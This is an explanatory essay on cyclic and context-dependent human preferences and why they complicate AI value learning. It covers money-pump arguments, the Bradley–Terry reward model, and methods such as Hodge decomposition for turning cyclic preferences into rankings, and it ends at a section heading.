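# Cyclic and context-dependent preferences in models of human values

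## General and context-dependent preferences: the basic problem

A preference is a comparison between two options, such as preferring tea to coffee. Preferences are cyclic when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They are context-dependent when they hold only in particular circumstances, such as late at night or when no third option is available. Both kinds complicate value learning, the attempt to infer what people want from their choices, judgments or statements so that an AI system can act on it.

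Value learning relies on preferences partly because "values" is hard to define. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* surveys 94 papers on the subject, most of which never define values and use preferences in their place. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise what they regard as the dominant practice, which is to treat preferences as an adequate representation of human values, express them as a single numerical function, and build systems that maximise it.

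Anyone modeling a person's preferences has to decide how finely to describe them. *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (Worley, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with desserts. "I like cake better than cookies" is a general preference, which compares kinds of things and leaves out the circumstances. It applies well beyond the occasion that revealed it, but a set of such preferences can be cyclic, and then no ranking fits them. "I like cake better than cookies at this precise moment" is a context-dependent preference. It avoids the cycle but is little use for any other moment.

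Worley took this as a sign that preferences are the wrong level of description, and proposed studying the process in the brain that generates decisions. Replying to Worley's post, Charlie Steiner said that an AI system should learn values at the higher level of preferences, and Rohin Shah doubted that anyone needs a precise account of human values before building a system that respects them. Neither reply removes the dilemma for a system that learns from preferences.

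### Preferences, rankings and utility

A preference relation records which of two options a person ranks higher, for some or all pairs of options. "Prefers A to B" is usually written A ≻ B. A relation is complete if, for every pair, the person either prefers one option or is indifferent between them. Real preferences are often incomplete, which may do no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that someone who knows which of five objects she likes best does not need to rank the other four.

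Transitivity is the condition that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Cycles violate it, as do some milder patterns. Suppose there are a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the last. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but clearly prefers the first cup to the thousandth, so their indifference is not transitive. These preferences contain no cycle, though, and a model can accommodate them by scoring the cups by sweetness and predicting a preference only where the gap in scores is large enough to taste, while no similar method works for a cycle.

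A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. No utility function can represent a cycle, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself. If a preference relation is complete and transitive and the number of options is finite, a utility function always exists. For example, each option's score can be the number of options it beats. Only the order of the scores matters at this stage, so scores of 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 represent the same ranking.

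A learner, meaning here any system that infers preferences from data, can use a ranking to identify the best option and to predict choices that nobody has observed. If preferences form a cycle, such as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, every option loses to another, so the rule "choose something that nothing else beats" selects nothing. If preferences can be ranked, a learner that has seen a person take A over B and B over C can expect the person to take A over C. Ten options make 45 pairs, but nine comparisons between neighbours in the ranking are enough to predict the choice in every pair. Researchers who test the preferences of people and animals routinely build rankings this way, and *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* recommends that they also report how often triplets of options are intransitive, as a check on the result.

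Without such structure, the learner has only a list of comparisons, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as wasteful of space and nearly useless in a new situation. They think utility functions have been so useful in practice because people design them to be compact. But a preference relation predicts choices only among options it already ranks, as Dietrich and List (2016) observe in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*. A ranking of cake, cookies and fruit doesn't cover sorbet until someone relates it to the other three, perhaps by its sweetness. Cyclic preferences also face the money-pump argument, which says that a person who has them can end up paying for a series of trades that returns them to the option they started with.

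### The dessert example

Suppose that one person makes three choices in a week.

| Occasion | Takes | Passes over | General record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, after lunch | cake | cookies | cake ≻ cookies |
| Wednesday, in a hurry | cookies | fruit | cookies ≻ fruit |
| Saturday, after a week of sweets | fruit | cake | fruit ≻ cake |

The last column is a cycle. Whichever dessert a learner places at the top, one of the three choices contradicts it.

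If the record includes the day and circumstances of each choice, the conflict disappears. "Cake on Monday after lunch" and "cake on Saturday after a week of sweets" are now separate options, so no option occurs twice and the preferences cannot form a cycle. Enough added context removes any cycle in this way. But transitivity can only link preferences that share an option, and these no longer do. The record is now three unconnected facts, which imply nothing about what the diner would choose on Tuesday, or even what the same diner would have chosen on Wednesday, in the same hurry, if cake had been offered.

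Some descriptions fall in between, such as "in a hurry, prefers cookies to fruit", which also covers other occasions when the person is in a hurry. This description rests on a guess that the hurry affected the choice and the weekday did not, which one observed choice cannot confirm. *[Rough notes, BAIS] Human values and cyclical preferences*, a set of working notes by three people, treats the problem as one of finding the right level of abstraction. A learner that is too concrete concludes that people want to raise their left arm by two centimetres on a certain date in a certain place, while one that is too abstract concludes that they care only about money. The notes also mention a round trip through three cities. If the record holds only the moves, the traveller seems to prefer each city to the one before, in a circle, though it is normal to want to see three places and go home.

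### Three kinds of context

Some fields define "context" more broadly than others. Simonson and Tversky, who studied consumer choice, use it to mean the set of options on offer, though they note that other writers include further features of the setting. The broad sense is more useful for value learning. It includes the person's state and history, the options on offer, and the wording of the question.

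A person's state and history include hunger, haste and a week of eating sweets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the correlation between blood sugar and feeding behaviour, and explanations of behaviour based on habit, as evidence that preferences really do change over time. History can also include what other people have done. Dietrich and List imagine a professor who votes for a university reform if the dean and president have followed the proper procedure, and against the same reform if they have not.

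The menu is the set of options available in a choice. In a standard example, a dinner guest, Erna, can have the last apple in the basket or nothing, and out of politeness takes nothing. If the menu had also included an orange, she would have taken the apple. An orange she does not want therefore changes her choice between the apple and nothing. The effect is also common in markets. Tversky and Simonson report in *Context-Dependent Preferences* (1993) that adding a product to a range can raise the share of buyers who choose one of the existing products. Neither pattern fits a fixed ranking of the options.

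Dietrich and List recount framing experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants reversed their choices between the same two options after a small change in their wording, although the experimenters had taken care to keep the information the same.

A designer has reason to treat these differently. A system should offer a hungry diner something different from what it offers a full one, but it probably shouldn't revise its estimate of what the diner likes because a waiter rephrased the question. Menu effects are harder to classify. Erna has a good reason to leave the apple, while a shopper drawn to one brand by the arrival of another may have none. Dietrich and List suggest distinguishing such cases by whether the context changes which properties of the options a person attends to, as they argue it does in many framing effects. Erna wants to be polite throughout, but whether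 taking an apple is polite depends on what else is in the basket. They add that a change in what a person attends to is not always a failing, and that a choice based on a constant concern is not always sensible.

### Three sources of an apparent cycle

The diner's choices form a cycle if one ignores the circumstances. This does not establish a cyclic preference, because random error, changing tastes, and combining several people's choices can all produce the same pattern.

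In a real cyclic preference, one person holds every preference in the cycle at the same time. This can arise when different features decide different comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green one, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one, while the other colours tie in each comparison. Our diner could have a cyclic preference within one afternoon if taste decided between cake and cookies, convenience between cookies and fruit, and health between fruit and cake. Some people seem to have such preferences. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) used response times to separate preference from noise in two sets of choices between lotteries, and concluded that a substantial share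 of the transitivity violations were genuine.

Random error can produce cycles even when the underlying ranking is fixed. Suppose the diner always ranks cake above cookies above fruit, but gets each of the three pairwise choices wrong independently with probability e. A cycle appears if only the choice between cake and fruit is wrong, which has probability e(1−e)², or if only that choice is right, which has probability e²(1−e). The total probability is e(1−e). With an error rate of 10%, about 9% of such triples are cyclic, compared with 25% for someone choosing by coin toss.

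Preferences that change from day to day can look like a cycle, even to an observer with plenty of data. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student who offers his adviser pairs of meeting places, thirty times for each pair. The adviser teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday and always picks whichever place is nearer, so her choices cannot form a cycle on any one day. Over all the days together, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times, which looks like a stable cycle.

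The same thing could be true of the diner. Suppose the full rankings, best first, are cake, cookies, fruit on Mondays; cookies, fruit, cake on Wednesdays; and fruit, cake, cookies on Saturdays. Each is transitive and agrees with the choice in the table. Over many weeks, if every pair is offered equally often on each day, the diner chooses cake over cookies, cookies over fruit, and fruit over cake two thirds of the time each. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that a person who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. Many experimenters have used this condition as their test of transitivity, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that a person can fail it without ever having had a cyclic preference.

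The same cycle can arise with three people in place of the three days. Each person has a sensible ranking, but a majority prefers cake to cookies, cookies to fruit, and fruit to cake. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF (2025)* notes that it can arise when developers combine several evaluators' judgments to train an AI system. Pairwise data also hide differences between groups. Suppose half of one group ranks cake first, cookies second, and fruit third, and the other half ranks them in reverse. A second group is split between cookies, cake, fruit and the reverse of that order. Both groups tie on every pair, so single votes from anonymous members could never tell them apart, even though only the second group has members who like cookies best. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment (2026)* cites a general result that when annotators differ, learning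 the mix of preferences among them requires rankings of three or more responses.

The right response to a cycle depends on its cause, which a learner cannot identify from the cycle alone. More data will average out random error. If a person's taste changes from day to day, more data on the same pairs will only make the cycle look firmer, and the learner needs a record of the day each choice was made. If the data combine several people's choices, it needs some record of who made each one. If the preference really is cyclic, there is no ranking to find.

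### The Bradley–Terry formula

Most preference data for AI systems come from people who compare two outputs and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores outputs by how much people are likely to prefer them, and then train the language model towards high scores. The step from scores to choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, still describe as the standard:

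P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and the probability of choosing A depends on the gap between them. It is one half when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by 1, and about 88% when A leads by 2. The formula allows for error by giving the lower-scoring option some chance of being picked. Boltzmann rationality, the usual model of noisy choice in value learning, makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When there are two options, setting β to 1 and treating U as the score gives Bradley–Terry.

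The formula cannot express a cycle, and the proof takes two lines:

P(A over B) is above one half exactly when r(A) > r(B). A cycle would therefore need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

Koriyama and Liang (2026) make the same point in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, stating that no set of scores can put all three probabilities in a loop above one half. A larger reward model or more data does not help, because the restriction comes from giving each option a single number. When the formula is fitted to the three dessert choices by maximum likelihood, the usual method, it gives cake, cookies and fruit equal scores and predicts a probability of one half for every pair. It does the same with the two-thirds majorities of the diner whose taste changes by the day, although knowing the day is enough to predict that diner's choices.

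In language-model training, however, the score usually depends on the prompt as well as the response, so the term is r(x, A), where x is the prompt. The argument against cycles then applies only to responses to the same prompt. If x is instead the occasion, the formula fits all three dessert choices, with cake ahead of cookies on Monday and fruit ahead of cake on Saturday. The scores for Tuesday depend entirely on the model's assumptions about what Tuesday has in common with the other days.

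## What cyclic preferences cost: the money-pump argument and its assumptions

Recording the occasion of each choice removes a cycle caused by changing tastes. Other cycles can arise within a single afternoon, from values that stay the same. Suppose the diner judges desserts by taste, convenience and health, and prefers whichever of two desserts is better on at least two of the three. The slice of cake is small and has less sugar than the cookies, but eating it requires a plate and a fork.

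| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | cake | cookies | fruit |
| Convenience | cookies | fruit | cake |
| Health | fruit | cake | cookies |

Cake beats cookies on taste and health, cookies beat fruit on taste and convenience, and fruit beats cake on convenience and health. The diner's preferences therefore form a cycle, although each row of the table is an ordinary ranking that stays the same in every comparison. This is the Condorcet paradox with criteria in place of voters.

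Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, uses this structure against a common view in ethics that "better than" must be transitive if a thing's value does not depend on what it is compared with. He gives every option a fixed score on each dimension of value and shows that the rule for combining the scores can be enough to produce a cycle, although adding them never does. Suppose cake, cookies and fruit score 10, 5 and 0 for taste, and first, second and third place on each of the other two criteria earn 3, 2 and 1. The totals are 13, 9 and 5, which rank cake first, then cookies, then fruit. The majority rule still puts fruit above cake, because fruit scores higher on two of the three criteria and the rule ignores the size of the differences.

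Muñoz thinks this makes majority rule a poor way to combine values, since an option can be better on two criteria but vastly worse on the third. He borrows a more natural cycle from the philosopher Larry Temkin, who was deciding whether to have a fireplace. The basic model seemed well worth $800 and a better one seemed well worth another $300, but Temkin wouldn't spend $1,100 on any amount of fireside comfort. His preference depends on comfort when the difference in cost is moderate and on cost when it is large.

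### How the pump works

The money-pump argument is meant to show that anyone with cyclic preferences is irrational. Suppose the diner starts with the cake, and a waiter charges $1 for each exchange.

1. The diner prefers fruit to cake, and pays $1 to exchange the cake for fruit.
2. The diner prefers cookies to fruit, and pays another $1 to exchange the fruit for cookies.
3. The diner prefers cake to cookies, and pays a third $1 to get the cake back.

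The diner now has the original cake and $3 less, and the waiter can start again.

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) published the first money-pump example, which Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation inspired. Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank outweighs $500, but he prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. His department head sells him one job after another, charging $25 for each switch.

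The modern form of the argument is stricter. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defines a money-pump argument as one that describes a possible situation in which a person pays for something they could have kept for free, despite knowing every offer in advance. Without that knowledge, the loss would prove little, since anyone can lose money to a better-informed trader.

The waiter's scheme depends on three assumptions about the diner. First, the diner must prefer cake to cookies even when switching costs a dollar, and likewise for the other trades. Second, the diner must accept each trade without thinking about the next one. Third, earlier trades must not affect what the diner wants now.

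### The fee

The assumption about the fee is the easiest to defend. A diner who only slightly prefers cake to cookies might refuse to pay $1 to switch, but the waiter can charge a cent. Gustafsson's principle is that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, so a small enough payment will not change the preference. If even a cent is too much, the waiter can ask the diner to accept a small chance of losing it. The waiter can also ask for something other than money, as long as the diner cares about it. A diner who would give up nothing to get cake instead of cookies is hard to distinguish from one who doesn't mind which they get.

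### Looking ahead

The assumption that the diner never looks ahead is much less plausible. A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *a confusion about preference orderings*, argues that the money pump works only on an agent that cannot plan. In its simplest example, which has no cycle, an agent is in state A and likes state C best, but can reach C only through B, which it likes less than A. The agent should go to B and then to C, even though the first move makes it worse off. A preference for A over B therefore doesn't determine whether a planning agent will accept an offer of B.

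The post applies this to the money pump. An agent that foresees where the trades lead will not complete the cycle. An agent that cannot foresee this will get into trouble even with well-ordered preferences, because it will never accept a temporary loss, so the problem is its lack of planning rather than its cyclic preferences. The post adds that returning to A is harmless if A includes everything the agent cares about. The loop costs the agent something only because it also cares about money and cannot get it back, and a planner can take that into account.

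The objection succeeds against the waiter's scheme, and Gustafsson accepts it. A diner who knows all three offers can reason backwards from the last. If they held the cookies, they would pay to exchange them for the cake. Exchanging fruit for cookies would therefore lead them back to the cake, $3 poorer, and they would rather keep the fruit. So they make the first exchange and refuse the second, ending up with fruit for $1, which they prefer to the cake they started with.

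But the waiter can rearrange the offers. Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published one such arrangement in 2020, which Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump. The diner again starts with cake and knows the whole sequence of offers, and the sequence ends as soon as the diner accepts one.

1. The diner may pay $1 to keep the cake and hear no more offers.
2. A diner who refuses may exchange the cake for cookies, free of charge.
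3. A diner who refuses again may exchange the cake for fruit, also free.

At the third offer, the diner would take the fruit because they prefer it to cake. The second offer is therefore a choice between cookies and fruit, and the diner would take the cookies. The first offer is then a choice between cake with $1 less and cookies. The diner prefers the cake even at that price, so they pay the $1. They could have kept the same cake without paying by refusing all three offers.

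Looking ahead causes the loss here, so the ability to plan doesn't prevent it. This version also avoids a weakness in an earlier pump for planners, which assumed that people still trust their own future judgment after making an irrational choice. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't need that assumption, because the diner's rational choice comes first and ends the sequence. Gustafsson shows that a longer sequence can extract more than a million dollars, though he thinks any payment, however small, is enough for the argument.

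### Sticking to a plan

The diner can also avoid the pump by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and then doing so. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, another LessWrong post, recommends this strategy. The agent surveys the possible endings, picks one in which nobody has pumped it, and follows the plan that leads there. The post objects that Gustafsson excludes the strategy by assumption. His principle of "decision-tree separability" makes the rationality of a choice depend only on what the person can still reach from that point, so the diner may remember past offers but must give them no weight.

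*Money-Pump Arguments* defends the principle by examining how the plan would work at the third offer, when the diner is holding cake and prefers fruit. The diner might refuse the fruit while still preferring it, which Gustafsson calls irrational because the preference is supposed to cover everything the diner cares about. Or making the plan might have changed the diner's preferences, so that they now prefer cake to fruit. In that case the preferences are no longer cyclic, and a person who must give up cyclic preferences to avoid being pumped has conceded the argument. The diner might also care about keeping to plans, or about not being pumped. Gustafsson replies that the chance to keep the cake for free is a sunk cost once it has passed, and that caring about a sunk cost for its own sake is irrational.

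The argument depends heavily on that last reply, which is open to doubt. Gustafsson acknowledges that the reply goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice, because it restricts what a person may reasonably want. Many people resent paying for something that was free a moment ago, and would give up a dessert to avoid it. A system that has to learn what people value cannot leave out a preference because it is irrational under some theory. The pump fails for a diner who feels this resentment strongly enough. The drawback is that the diner must turn down the fruit and eat the cake.

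A reply to the post about memoryless agents calls the setting without memory a toy problem and argues that acyclic preferences are more useful for describing any system that chooses by predicting the effects of its actions. This is a good reason for a designer to want an AI system's own goals to be acyclic, but a much weaker reason to expect acyclic preferences in the people the system is learning from.

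### Tastes that depend on the day

Some comments on *a confusion about preference orderings* raise the further doubt that an agent might enjoy going round the loop, if its preferences concern whole histories of the world. Its payments would then buy something it wants. In reply, one commenter gives the example of someone who likes green shirts at weekends and red ones on weekdays, and who may pay $1 to change shirts every Saturday and every Monday. The payments go on indefinitely, but this person is not being money-pumped, because they get the shirt they want each time.

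Now suppose that, for next Monday alone, the same person prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. They hold a ticket for a red shirt on Monday, exchange it for a yellow ticket, exchange that for a green one, and pay $1 to get the red ticket back. All the tickets are for the same day, so the date cannot explain the trades, and the person ends up with the original ticket and a dollar less. As the commenter points out, the pump needs only that the trades themselves make no difference to how much the person likes the result. (It also needs someone who doesn't look ahead, or else the upfront version.)

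The diner whose tastes differ on Monday, Wednesday and Saturday is like the person who changes shirts for the weekend. An assistant that paid $1 on each of those days to get the dessert its user wanted would be doing its job. The diner who applies all three criteria in a single afternoon is like the holder of the Monday tickets. Davidson and colleagues made the same distinction in 1955, when they answered the objection that tastes change by treating one thing at two times as two alternatives. The philosopher John Broome and others have argued that such redescription needs limits, because otherwise it could excuse any sequence of choices.

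### Baumann's defence of intransitive preferences

Some philosophers deny that cycles are irrational. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) describes Fred, who is choosing between a slice of pizza for $2, a plate of spaghetti for $4, and saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6 for lunch. An extra $2 hardly matters to Fred, so he prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti. An extra $4 does matter, so he prefers pizza to saltimbocca. This cycle has the same structure as Mr. S.'s preferences among three jobs. For each pair of dishes, Baumann scores one option's advantage over the other in taste and in money, then adds the two scores.

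| Comparison | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Every total is positive, so Fred has a cycle. Baumann attributes it to Fred using two criteria, one of which is non-linear, so that doubling a difference in price more than doubles its importance. He argues that preferences may be intransitive without being irrational whenever both conditions hold, and he expects them to hold for most important decisions. He still requires transitivity when only one criterion matters, so someone who cares only about taste is making a mistake if he prefers bananas to apples, apples to peaches and peaches to bananas.

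Baumann also builds a cycle from the example of the coffee drinker who cannot taste a single grain of sugar. If each added grain comes with an extra cent, the drinker prefers every cup to the one before it. But at 10,000 grains the coffee is so disgusting that $100 doesn't make up for it, and the drinker would rather have the first cup and its single cent.

He replies that a rational person would see what was happening in the money pump and refuse the deal, and that someone who could not have seen it was merely unlucky. He also says the argument begs the question by assuming that people can always avoid intransitive preferences. At worst, he argues, it would show that Fred is irrational in a way that is nobody's fault.

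The Upfront Money Pump is the best answer to the advice to refuse the offers. Suppose Fred starts with the saltimbocca and someone offers to leave him alone for a cent. If he declines, the later offers will lead him to the spaghetti, and he prefers saltimbocca to spaghetti by far more than a cent. He foresees this and pays, so his loss isn't due to poor foresight or bad luck. The charge of begging the question is also weaker once Gustafsson's premises are laid out, because none of them is transitivity. They include reasoning backwards from later choices, not knowingly paying for what one could keep for free, and ignoring parts of the decision that are out of reach. Baumann can still reject one of these premises, but he has to say which, and rejecting the obvious candidate leads back to the dispute about sticking to a plan.

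Going from pizza to saltimbocca costs Fred $4 whether he does it in one step or two, but in his scores the $4 counts for 0.799 in the single step and 0.002 when he goes by way of spaghetti. A critic can fairly say that Fred overlooks small sums that add up. Baumann would not accept that $4 has one correct weight, because he holds that options have value only in comparison with other options, and he calls his scoring function a "theoretical fiction". A learner that observes Fred's three choices cannot tell whether his disregard for $2 is part of what he values or a mistake he would like help with, and which lunch it should choose for him depends on the answer.

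### The cost when nobody is exploiting anyone

Gustafsson's argument concerns what is rational in any possible situation, however improbable. He says it is not meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to do harm. A system that chooses on a person's behalf faces a more ordinary problem, which arises even when no one is trying to exploit the person's preferences.

Davidson and colleagues had already pointed out that whichever job Mr. S. takes, he would rather have another, so he cannot make what they call a rational choice. Baumann, who defends Fred's preferences, agrees that Fred has no best lunch. He advises Fred to just pick one, and accepts that a theory of rationality cannot tell Fred which. A commenter on *a confusion about preference orderings* considers the lack of a best option the real trouble with cycles, since a person with such preferences has no answer when asked which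 of the three they want. The post acknowledges in a footnote that a cycle may leave a planning agent with nothing definite to plan for.

The economist Gordon Tullock tried to use this to prove that cyclic preferences are impossible. He argued that someone who picks A from A, B and C prefers A to both of the others, which contradicts their preference for C over A. Baumann answers that people compare options two at a time and have no separate three-way preference that could contradict the cycle. On this view Fred's preferences are consistent, but someone ordering lunch for him still can't work out from them which of the three options to choose.

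Some cycles do no damage of this kind. If the diner prefers ice cream to cake, cookies and fruit, a system can serve ice cream and ignore the cycle among the other three. When the ice cream runs out, the system has to choose from within the cycle. Gustafsson discusses a rule, due to Thomas Schwartz, that still works in this case. It excludes any option if another option beats both it and everything it beats. The rule excludes "cake and $1 less" because plain cake beats it in this way. Cake, cookies and fruit all pass, so the rule can stop the system from wasting the diner's money but doesn't determine which dessert to serve.

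Chance makes matters stranger. Imagine two tickets whose prizes depend on the roll of a die.

| Roll | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | cake | cookies |
| 3 or 4 | cookies | fruit |
| 5 or 6 | fruit | cake |

Each ticket gives a one-in-three chance of each dessert, but whatever the roll, the diner prefers the prize on ticket 1. A system that followed the usual rule of taking the option that does better in every case would pay to exchange ticket 2 for ticket 1, even though both offer the same chances. Baumann grants that anyone who accepts cyclic preferences has to modify that rule, but he does not propose a replacement.

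A simple assistant would probably run into the cycle without detecting it. Suppose it knows that the diner prefers cake to cookies, cookies to fruit, and fruit to cake. It goes through the menu one item at a time, comparing each new item with the one it has kept so far and keeping whichever the diner prefers. If the menu lists cake, cookies and fruit in that order, cake beats cookies and then loses to fruit, so the assistant orders fruit. The last item wins whatever the order, because the winner of the first comparison always loses to the remaining dessert.

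Because the diner's preferences form a cycle, whoever arranges the menu decides what the diner eats. A restaurant with too many cookies can list them last, and the assistant will order them after two comparisons that both agree with the diner's preferences. If the preferences were ranked, the same procedure would reach the same dessert from any starting point.

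## Turning a cyclic set of preferences into a ranking

A designer who doesn't want the order of the menu to decide the diner's dessert can have the assistant remove the cycle before ordering. Stuart Armstrong's *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* defines the general task, in which an AI system takes inconsistent data about one person's preferences and extracts a consistent reward function, which scores outcomes much as a utility function does. The system must overrule at least one of the person's preferences. Methods differ in which preferences they overrule and how much of the rest they keep.

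The online writer niplav (2023) compared in detail two methods that aim to produce preferences satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory, which include transitivity and completeness. Because niplav adopted these axioms for convenience and does not endorse them as an ideal of rationality, the comparison is useful even to someone who rejects the money-pump argument.

### Changing as few preferences as possible

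niplav represents preferences as a directed graph. Each option is a point, and an arrow runs from the preferred option to the other. If the person has never compared two options, there is no arrow between them. A ranking is a graph with exactly one arrow between every two options and no loops. The method looks for the ranking that takes the fewest edits to reach, where one edit adds or deletes one arrow, so reversing an arrow counts as two.

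A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose deletion leaves no loops. niplav proved that the rankings with the fewest edits are exactly those that come from deleting a smallest possible feedback arc set and then filling in the missing arrows without creating a new loop. In the diner's case, deleting any one of the three arrows removes the loop, so three rankings tie for the fewest edits.

| Preference overruled | Resulting ranking |
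|---|---|
| fruit over cake | cake, cookies, fruit |
| cake over cookies | cookies, fruit, cake |
| cookies over fruit | fruit, cake, cookies |

Each dessert comes first in one of the rankings. The cycle is gone, but the assistant still has no reason to order one dessert rather than another.

Ties like this become more common as the number of options grows. An example in niplav's earlier draft, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, has seven options and seven arrows, five of which form a loop, and the method finds 49 equally good rankings. Some of these differ only in where they put options that the person never compared. niplav later worked through every possible graph of up to five options. The counts imply that 28% of graphs with three options have a single best ranking, compared with 16% for four options and 10% for five. But on average, half the pairs in those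 graphs have either no arrow or arrows in both directions, so data that show a clear preference for most pairs may produce a single best ranking more often.

Finding even one best ranking is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The code in niplav's draft tries every ordering. Ten options have 3.6 million orderings, and fifteen have more than a trillion.

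Counting arrows also ignores how much each preference matters. Suppose someone prefers cake to both pie and cookies, prefers both of those to fruit, and prefers fruit to cake. This makes two loops, and both include the preference for fruit over cake. Reversing that one arrow removes both loops, while any other repair has to reverse at least two. The method therefore reverses that preference, however strongly the person holds it.

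### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a remainder

Preference strengths can break the tie. Suppose the diner prefers cake to cookies with strength 3, cookies to fruit with strength 2, and fruit to cake with strength 1. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) lists several ways to obtain such numbers, including the difference between two ratings and the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over the other. The natural extension of niplav's first method is to overrule as little total strength as possible. It removes the weakest arrow, fruit over cake, and ranks cake first, then cookies, then fruit. This overrules a strength of 1, while every other ranking overrules at least 2.

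Jiang and colleagues use a different method, Hodge decomposition, which divides the strength of each preference into a part that comes from a set of scores and a part that is purely cyclic. The method picks the scores whose differences come closest to the observed strengths, as measured by the sum of the squared errors. If the person has compared every pair, an option's score is the total strength of its wins minus the total strength of its losses, divided by the number of options.

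- Cake: (3 − 1) / 3 = 2/3
- Cookies: (2 − 3) / 3 = −1/3
- Fruit: (1 − 2) / 3 = −1/3

Cake comes first, and cookies and fruit tie. Subtracting the differences in score from the original strengths leaves the cyclic remainder.

| Preference | Strength | Difference in scores | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| cake over cookies | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| cookies over fruit | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| fruit over cake | 1 | −1 | 2 |

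The remainder is the same on every arrow, so it gives no dessert an advantage. Jiang and colleagues use its size as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. The squared strengths add up to 14, of which the scores account for 2 and the remainder for 12, or 86%. With a remainder that large, an assistant should put little trust in the ranking. Cutting the weakest arrow instead makes the same preferences look nearly consistent, because it discards only one sixth of the total strength.

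Jiang and colleagues had in mind large datasets with many gaps, such as Netflix film ratings with 99% of the possible entries missing. In such data the remainder can come from loops of three options or from longer loops of options that people have mostly not compared directly. If nearly all of it comes from loops of three, the ranking may still be reliable on a coarse scale. They imagine gourmets who cannot agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer anything in the second set to anything in the first. They don't assume that such loops are noise, and they note that even one person who judges by several criteria can have cyclic preferences.

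Hodge decomposition is also much faster than searching for the fewest edits. Doubling the number of options takes about eight times as much computation, so it can handle large datasets.

### What each method discards

Cutting the weakest arrow discards the preference for fruit over cake and keeps the direction of the other two. The Hodge scores also put cake above fruit, and they tie cookies with fruit. If the restaurant has only cookies and fruit, an assistant that relies on the scores will treat them as equal, although the diner clearly prefers the cookies. If it has only fruit and cake, both methods lead the assistant to order cake, although the diner prefers fruit. A sensible design would therefore keep the original comparisons and use them whenever they settle the choice.

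The methods also respond differently to small changes in the data. Suppose the preference for cake over cookies rises from 3 to 4. The Hodge score for cookies falls to −2/3, below that for fruit, so the ranking reverses the diner's preference between the two. Cutting the weakest arrow gives the same ranking as before. If instead the preference for fruit over cake rises from 1 to 2.1, the weakest arrow becomes cookies over fruit, and cutting it moves fruit from last place to first. The Hodge scores still put cake first, at 0.3, with fruit at about 0.03. Sudden jumps are a serious fault when the strengths are estimated from a few choices.

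niplav also tested whether the methods leave consistent parts of a person's preferences alone. Someone might have consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products but not about food in general, and a good repair would not reorder the fruits. Neither method guarantees this, though in tests on small graphs the fewest-edits method preserved consistent parts more often on average. Larger divisions are safer. If a person prefers every option in one group to every option in another, the fewest-edits method always keeps the first group on top. niplav could not prove the same for Hodge decomposition, but it held for every graph of up to five options and for random samples of graphs with up to thirteen.

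No method can preserve every consistent part without producing a huge number of rankings. The proof, by niplav, uses a stack of n three-way cycles, with every option in one cycle preferred to every option in the cycles below it. Each of the largest consistent parts contains one arrow from each cycle, so there are 3ⁿ of them. A ranking can keep at most two of the three arrows in each cycle, so it contains at most 2ⁿ of these parts. Covering them all therefore takes at least 1.5ⁿ rankings, which means at least 58 for ten cycles.

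These losses matter less if the cycles come from random error, because the overruled preferences were mistakes. niplav cites work by Kirchner (2022) in which a neural network recovered the correct order even when 10% of the comparisons were noise. But if the diner really holds all three preferences, the repair discards a real preference.

### Preferences as directions of change

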